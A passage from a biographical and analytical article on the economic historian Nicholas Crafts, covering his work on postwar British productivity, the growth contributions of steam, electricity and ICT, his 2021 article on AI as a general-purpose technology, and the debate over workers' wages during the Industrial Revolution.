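In 2003 Alan Booth challenged what he called the "manufacturing failure hypothesis", the idea that British manufacturers' poor performance caused the country's slow growth in the long boom. Broadberry and Crafts replied that year by restating their view for 1950–79. The regional comparison helps their case because it covers the whole economy and allows for Britain's higher starting income. Growth still fell short on this comparison, even if manufacturers did better than their reputation suggests. But the comparison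 does not show what caused the shortfall, and most of the direct evidence on cartels and unions comes from manufacturing.

### Recovery after 1979

Crafts used the later period to test whether stronger competition had raised productivity, as it should have if weak competition had held it back. The average effective rate of tariff protection fell from 9.3 per cent in 1968 to 4.7 per cent in 1979 and 1.2 per cent in 1986. Industrial subsidies, at constant prices, fell from £9 billion in 1969 to £5 billion in 1979 and £0.3 billion in 1990. Margaret Thatcher's governments also privatised state industries, deregulated finance and other services, and restricted the unions. But about half of the fall in tariff protection came before she took office in 1979, and effective laws against cartels came only in 1998, after she had left.

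Firms responded much as Crafts expected. Stephen Nickell and colleagues found that when a firm's excess profits fell from 15 to 5 per cent of value added, its TFP growth rose by 1 percentage point, but only if it had no dominant outside shareholder to press its managers. Charles Bean and Crafts found that dealing with several unions slowed TFP growth from the 1950s to the 1970s, but not after 1979. Deregulated services also invested heavily in ICT in the 1990s.

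The national figures fit less well. In 1979 output per hour in the market sector was 57 per cent higher in West Germany than in Britain, and 12 per cent higher in France. By 1991 the gaps had widened to 61 and 23 per cent. Britain then narrowed both gaps quickly, and in 2007 Germany (now including the east) was 19 per cent ahead and France 9 per cent. On these figures, Britain gained on both countries only after Thatcher had left office. An older whole-economy series, which Crafts used in *Productivity Growth in West Germany and the U.K* (1992), shows West Germany's lead shrinking from 13 to 5 per cent between 1979 and 1986 while France's grew. The reforms may have taken years to work, but the timing also allows other explanations.

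Output per person recovered more than output per hour because a larger share of British people had jobs and they worked longer hours. Crafts argued that the hourly comparison was unfair to Britain because French and German labour-market rules kept many less productive workers out of employment, which raised the average for those who remained. Adjusting for this would reduce the 2007 gaps by roughly 6 and 8 points. Mark Koyama, in the review that DeLong reposted, admired the 2018 book but thought it covered these years too briefly and with too little evidence.

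### Europe and the slowdown after 2008

Britain joined the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, in 1973. During the 1960s an index of trade costs between France and Germany fell by a fifth, while the index for Britain and France fell by only a tenth. In the 1970s the index for Britain and France fell by a third. Crafts estimated that joining eventually raised British GDP by 8 to 10 per cent, mainly by increasing trade and strengthening competition.

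Economists usually reach such a figure in two steps. They first estimate how much membership increased trade, using an equation that predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. They then multiply that by an estimate of how much trade adds to income. For illustration, if membership raised trade by 30 per cent, and each extra 1 per cent of trade raised income by 0.3 per cent, the gain would be 9 per cent. The second step is weaker because countries that grow for other reasons also trade more. Crafts had met the same difficulty in his 1973 exchange with Kravis.

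Britain's recovery relative to other countries ended with the global financial crisis. In 2020 Crafts and Terence Mills examined whether the slowdown that followed had any precedent. For each earlier downturn, they projected the previous trend in labour productivity forward and measured how far below it productivity was ten years later. In 2018 productivity was 19.7 per cent below its pre-2008 trend, nearly double the worst earlier shortfall in 250 years. They suggested that the financial crisis, the fading effect of ICT and the approach of Brexit had together caused the slowdown. Mills still called it unprecedented in the CAGE Research Centre's tribute to Crafts.

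Britain has not made up the loss since. According to Soft Machines' *The UK's continuing economic growth crisis*, which uses official figures from November 2025, GDP per person is 29 per cent, or £16,500, lower than it would have been if the 1955–2008 trend had continued. This measures output per person, not output per hour, so it is not directly comparable with the 19.7 per cent. The gap also widens every year that growth stays below the old rate, and nobody knows whether Britain could have kept that rate up. Weak competition may explain why Britain fell behind after the war, but it does not look like a promising explanation for the slowdown after 2008, which came without any return to the tariffs and cartels of the 1930s.

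### Economic geography

Crafts also studied why industries stay where they are. In 1900 a belt from New England to the Midwest produced about 80 per cent of American manufactures, and remained dominant until the 1960s. Many scholars had attributed this to its coal and other natural resources. Alexander Klein and Crafts used census data for 1880–1920 to compare these advantages with market potential, a measure of how many customers a place can reach and how cheaply. They found that market potential was central. Factories near many buyers could produce on a larger scale, and factories that supplied one another gained from being close together, which drew in more factories. Natural resources mattered at first, but their influence faded. With Nikolaus Wolf, Crafts found that access to markets had helped concentrate the British cotton industry in Lancashire by 1838, along with water power and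 coal.

### CAGE, teaching and government advice

Crafts headed the LSE's economic history department from 1996 to 1999. At Warwick he won the competition for a national research centre, CAGE, and became its founding director. Economists and historians there used historical evidence to study present-day problems. His University of Warwick CV lists grants to CAGE from the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funding body, of £3.6 million for 2010–14 and £3.47 million for 2015–19.

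Crafts lectured at the Civil Service College from 1978 to 2001 and taught microeconomics to Treasury staff from 1997 to 2005. In 2005 he advised the Treasury on the Eddington review of transport and the economy, for which he and Leunig wrote a 65-page history of transport's contribution to growth. After the 2008 crisis he edited a book with Peter Fearon on the policy lessons of the 1930s depression. Leunig recalls in the CAGE Research Centre tribute that Crafts accepted invitations only if he thought the person asking was "sensible" and he had something new to tell them. He turned down an event with Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, at 11 Downing Street.

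When Gordon Brown claimed that Crafts's work showed that Brown had ended "boom and bust", Crafts objected publicly. Leunig thinks Crafts was plainly right at the time, and the financial crisis soon made Brown's claim look much worse.

Crafts received a CBE in 2014 "For services to Economic Policy", according to the government's official list, *Birthday Honours 2014* (2015). *Professor Nicholas Crafts CBE*, a profile by NIESR, the economic research institute whose council he chaired, instead gives the reason as services to economics. Leunig found the official wording surprising at first sight, since by his count only about a dozen of Crafts's publications were mainly about policy. He thought the honour recognised Crafts's years of teaching civil servants and his work for almost twenty government and other policy commissions.

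## Steam, electricity, computers and AI, 2001–2023

In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American firms had bought many computers by then, yet labour productivity in US business grew by only 1.4 per cent a year between 1974 and 1990. Growth picked up after 1995, and economists argued over whether computers were finally raising productivity. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, compared information and communications technology (ICT) with steam in Britain and electricity in the United States to judge whether computers had really been slow to have an effect. He concluded that ICT's contribution was already fairly large before 1995.

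Steam, electricity and ICT are the usual examples of a general-purpose technology. Crafts took the definition from Richard Lipsey and two co-authors: such a technology initially has much room for improvement, eventually is widely used for many purposes, and makes other inventions and investments more valuable. By contrast, Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, gives the example of an improved bread oven, which helps only bakers. Theorists had suggested that a general-purpose technology might do little for productivity at first, or even lower it, while firms learned to use it and reorganised their work.

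### Measuring a technology's contribution

Crafts adapted a method that Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the US Federal Reserve, had used for computers. It extends ordinary growth accounting by separating out one technology:

contribution to labour productivity growth = the technology's income share × growth of its capital per worker + its output share × TFP growth in producing it

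Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830, but income from steam engines was only 0.4 per cent of national income. Capital deepening in steam therefore added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth (0.004 × 3.9). Even if horsepower had grown ten times as fast, it would have added less than 0.2 points. A new technology can hardly affect national growth early on, however good it is, because so few people have it.

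The second part of the formula was harder to estimate for steam. Crafts used the fall in the cost of steam power to its users, much as Fogel had done for railway freight. Between 1870 and 1910 the annual cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 at constant prices. With 9.66 million horsepower in use, the saving came to £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. Over forty years, that is about 0.05 percentage points a year.

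The formula leaves out spillovers, the gains that a technology makes possible in other industries and that its producers are not paid for.

### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added to British labour productivity growth from then until 1910. The last column below gives the figures from the published version, Crafts (2004), as he later reprinted them.

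| Period | Stationary engines, 2003 | Railways, 2003 | Total, 2003 | Total, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

(Percentage points a year.)

Steam had almost no effect on labour productivity growth before 1830, and its effect peaked about a century after Watt's invention. Even then it supplied only about a third of that growth, which averaged 1.2 per cent a year in 1831–73. Until 1870, most of steam's contribution came from railways.

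The main reason for the delay was cost. Watt's engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so water power remained cheaper for many mills. In 1830 steam and water each supplied about 160,000 horsepower. Early in the nineteenth century Arthur Woolf built high-pressure engines for Cornish tin mines, where coal was expensive, but such engines did not pay in textile mills until the Lancashire boiler appeared in the 1840s. The coal needed for a given amount of work fell from 12.5 lb with Watt's engine to 5 lb with high-pressure engines in mid-century and 2 lb in the early twentieth century. A horsepower cost a Lancashire mill £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but only £8 in 1870. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used almost none.

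The data for 1800–30 are poor. Crafts assumed that TFP in steam power did not grow in those years, and thought the true rate lay between −0.6 and 1.2 per cent a year. Steam was such a small part of the economy that this assumption makes no real difference. Spillovers could matter more, but they were probably small before 1850. Inventors had designed the main textile machines for other sources of power, and canals had already allowed cities such as Manchester and Birmingham to grow. After 1850, better engines and steamships may have had larger effects on the rest of the economy, which would strengthen the finding that steam's influence came late.

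These estimates help to explain why growth was slow during the Industrial Revolution. They are also evidence against an old theory that British growth slackened in the late nineteenth century because industry had run out of uses for steam. Crafts found that investment in steam engines added 0.11 percentage points a year to the growth of industrial output per worker in 1830–70, and 0.20 percentage points in 1870–1910.

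### Electricity and computers

In the 2002 paper with his accounts for the modernised industries, Crafts put steam's contribution at 0.24 points a year in 1830–60, electricity's in the United States at 0.54 in 1899–1929, and ICT's there at 0.61 in 1974–90. The electricity figure is not quite comparable with the other two because it includes 0.24 points of spillovers. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so managers had to arrange the machines around the shafts. Once each machine had its own electric motor, they could arrange the factory to suit the work. Without these spillovers, electricity contributed 0.30 points, only slightly more than steam.

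Crafts's later work gives some reason to prefer the lower figure. In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019) estimated US productivity for 38 industries between 1899 and 1941. They found that TFP had grown more slowly than the standard estimates implied, and that the growth was spread across many industries. In the 2017 working paper, Bakker and colleagues had rejected the idea that spillovers from inventions such as electricity drove American TFP growth. They mainly credited an innovation system that made it easy for new firms and products to displace old ones.

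In *Quantifying the Contribution of Technological Change to Economic Growth in Different Eras* (2003), Crafts used Oliner and Sichel's revised figures, which raised the estimates of ICT's contribution to US labour productivity growth to 0.68 percentage points a year in 1974–90 and 1.79 points after 1995. The first figure is half of all US labour productivity growth in the years that prompted Solow's remark, so computers were not the reason productivity was growing slowly. Crafts suggested that the real paradox was "that so much was expected of ICT".

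Part of ICT's lead over steam comes from how prices are measured. American statisticians count a faster computer at the same price as a fall in price, and nobody can properly make the same adjustment for steam engines. Crafts estimated that the adjustment added a little under 0.2 points to the ICT figure. Without it, ICT's contribution in 1974–90 would be about 0.5 points, still more than steam's at its peak.

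Crafts also concluded that the wait for a large effect had become shorter. He counted about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, and thought ICT had been faster still. This trend rests on only three technologies in two countries, and it depends on where one starts counting. The first commercial computers went on sale in the early 1950s, so if one counts from then, the surge after 1995 took about as long as electricity's. The evidence that ICT was already contributing a good deal in 1974–90 supports the claim that it was faster better than the length of the wait does.

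### The 2021 article on AI

Crafts applied these findings to AI in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, published in the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy* in September 2021, fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His main points were that AI would probably take time to affect productivity, that it might speed up research itself, and that the Industrial Revolution gave no good reason to expect AI to impoverish workers.

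The University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021) quotes Crafts at length on why new technologies take time to raise productivity. A technology improves step by step, its equipment gets cheaper, and firms have to reorganise before they gain much from it, so weak productivity figures in 2021 did not show that AI had failed. Crafts expected a significant effect "in a not-too-distant future", and sooner than with steam or electricity, because rich countries had better science, spent more on research and had more developed capital markets. He added that machine-learning systems are designed to improve themselves. He also warned that optimism about AI was no excuse for neglecting other policies, including those to strengthen competition.

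His second point was that AI might be an invention of a method of invention. The phrase goes back to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. The economist Zvi Griliches applied it in 1957 to hybrid corn, a technique for breeding a better variety for each locality. Building on a scheme by Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern, Crafts classed steam and electricity as general-purpose technologies only. He put ICT and deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind recent AI, in both categories.

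A technology that makes production more efficient raises output as it spreads, but growth slows again once everyone has it. A technology that makes research more productive can keep growth higher for longer, because it leads to further inventions. Crafts saw the Industrial Revolution this way. Its immediate effect on growth was small, but people had found better ways of turning knowledge into useful products, and technological progress did not die out as it had before. On this view, AI could be the basis of a fourth industrial revolution. ICT gives some reason for caution, because Crafts classified it too as an invention of a method of invention, yet he and Mills listed its fading effect among the causes of the slowdown after 2008.

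### Did the Industrial Revolution impoverish workers?

Crafts's third point contradicted a widely cited account by the economic historian Robert Allen. In 2009 Allen calculated that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840. Real wages rose by only 18 per cent on Allen's cost-of-living index, and by 12 per cent on Feinstein's estimates, which later writers often quoted. Allen called this lag in wages "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who had accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. He argued that the gains went to profits for decades, and that wages caught up only after the middle of the nineteenth century. Carl Benedikt Frey used this history as a warning about AI, as did Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo.

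Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, used Allen's own method to correct his figure for the rise in output per worker from 46 to 39 per cent. The more important change concerned prices. Comparing wages with the cost of living shows how well workers lived, but finding their share of national income requires comparing wages with the prices of what the economy produced. For example, if exported cotton cloth became much cheaper, output prices might fall by 20 per cent while the cost of living fell by only 5 per cent. If money wages stayed the same, workers could buy only about 5 per cent more, but their wages would have risen by 25 per cent relative to the prices of the goods they made.

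Allen had used the cost of living for both purposes, because annual figures for output prices did not exist until Broadberry and co-authors published theirs in 2015. Crafts kept Allen's real-wage series for living standards and used the new prices to recalculate labour's share:

| Year | Output per worker (1770 = 100) | Wages relative to cost of living (1770 = 100) | Wages relative to output prices (1770 = 100) | Labour's share of income, Crafts (%) | Labour's share of income, Allen 2009 (%) |
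|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61.0 | 56.5 |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 | 59.0 | 48.3 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 | 59.2 | 49.0 |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 167 | 60.2 | 44.4 |

In Crafts's figures, labour's share of national income fell in the late eighteenth century and then recovered. Profits made up 31.3 per cent of income in 1860, compared with 17.2 per cent in 1770, but nearly all of that gain came from landowners, whose share fell from 21.8 to 8.5 per cent. Other estimates support Crafts, including Allen's own later work, which used contemporary tables of income by social class and put labour's share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846.

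Workers' living standards still rose by only about 12 per cent in the fifty years to 1820. Crafts blamed slow productivity growth and a fast-growing population. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English population could grow by a little under 0.5 per cent a year without pushing wages down. Between 1770 and 1820 it grew by 1.13 per cent a year, which on past experience should have cut real wages by about a quarter.

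Some workers also suffered disastrous losses that averages don't show. Hand-loom weavers earned 75 pence a week in 1770 and 276 pence in 1805, after machines had made yarn cheap and plentiful. By 1830 the power loom had cut their earnings back to 75 pence. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Crafts acknowledged this but pointed out that new kinds of work also appeared. The share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6 per cent in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846. In the 2021 article he called for policies to help displaced workers move to new jobs.

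Allen's reading has remained influential. Kishtainy, writing in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, followed Crafts on how long steam took to have an effect but Allen on wages. Crafts and Allen hardly disagree about what wages could buy, and Crafts has the better evidence on labour's share of income. But his result is less reassuring about AI than it may seem. If productivity grew slowly during the Industrial Revolution, the period cannot show what happens to workers when a labour-saving technology raises productivity quickly. Crafts wrote that economists wanting an example of that "must look elsewhere".

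### AI after Crafts's article

Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, spread after Crafts had written. The OECD's *Is generative AI a general purpose technology?* found that it appeared to meet the usual tests: wide use, continuing improvement and a tendency to prompt further innovation. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) used the same two categories as Crafts to examine whether generative AI's effect on productivity growth would last.

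Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) responded most directly, in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*. They accepted Crafts's explanation of why steam was slow and used it to argue that AI should be faster. Steam started from almost nothing, and steam-engine production did not reach 4 per cent of GDP until the 1860s. That figure probably includes railways, whose output alone Crafts had put at 4 per cent of GDP in 1850–70. AI works mainly through software, and producing and delivering software already makes up about 4 per cent of GDP in some economies, so an improvement in software has a large weight in the growth formula from the beginning.

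Bontadini and colleagues calculated that software contributed 1.0 percentage point of the 2.0 per cent annual growth in US business labour productivity between 2017 and 2024, up from 0.4 points of 0.8 per cent in 2012–17. They estimated that AI could add as much as 1 percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. The argument about weights is convincing, but the calculation for 2017–24 covers all software, much of it unrelated to AI, and most of those years came before ChatGPT. They acknowledged that more research was needed to establish whether advances in AI had caused the acceleration.

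The forecasts by other economists that Bontadini and colleagues cite range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year of extra labour productivity growth over the next decade. Kishtainy judged in December 2025 that AI had so far contributed only modestly to productivity, and in spring 2026 Baily and colleagues still called its effect uncertain. Like Bontadini and colleagues, Crafts expected AI to work faster than steam or electricity, and they differ mainly over how much faster. Bontadini and colleagues' estimates treat AI as a better tool for producing software and other business knowledge, but leave out any revolutionary change in the way science is done. If AI brings such a change, its long-run effect could be larger than they calculated.

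### Sussex and unfinished work

Crafts wrote the papers on wages and AI at Sussex, where he had become a part-time professor in 2019. From December 2020 he also chaired the council of the National Institute of Economic and Social Research. He still held both posts when he died on 6 October 2023, according to the University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2023).

Crafts left several projects unfinished, which his co-authors describe in the CAGE Research Centre tribute. He and Terence Mills had begun examining whether economic growth is always exponential, as economists usually assume, or has sometimes been additive. Output that starts at 100 and grows exponentially by 10 per cent a year reaches 110 and then 121. If it instead grows additively by 10 a year, it reaches 110 and then 120, and the gap soon becomes very large. A second study with Mills was to test Oded Galor's unified growth theory, which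 holds that every country eventually escapes from stagnation, though at different times and speeds. Mills had completed the preliminary statistical work for both studies, but wrote that they were "in limbo" without Crafts to interpret the results.

Crafts left a draft paper, written with Paul Caruana Galizia and Max-Stephan Schulze, on how far access to markets explains why some countries grew rich in the nineteenth century. He had also been writing a book with Alexander Klein on the American manufacturing belt, from its rise in the nineteenth century to its decline into the "Rust Belt" of the 1970s and 1980s. Klein wrote that the book would carry Crafts's ideas.
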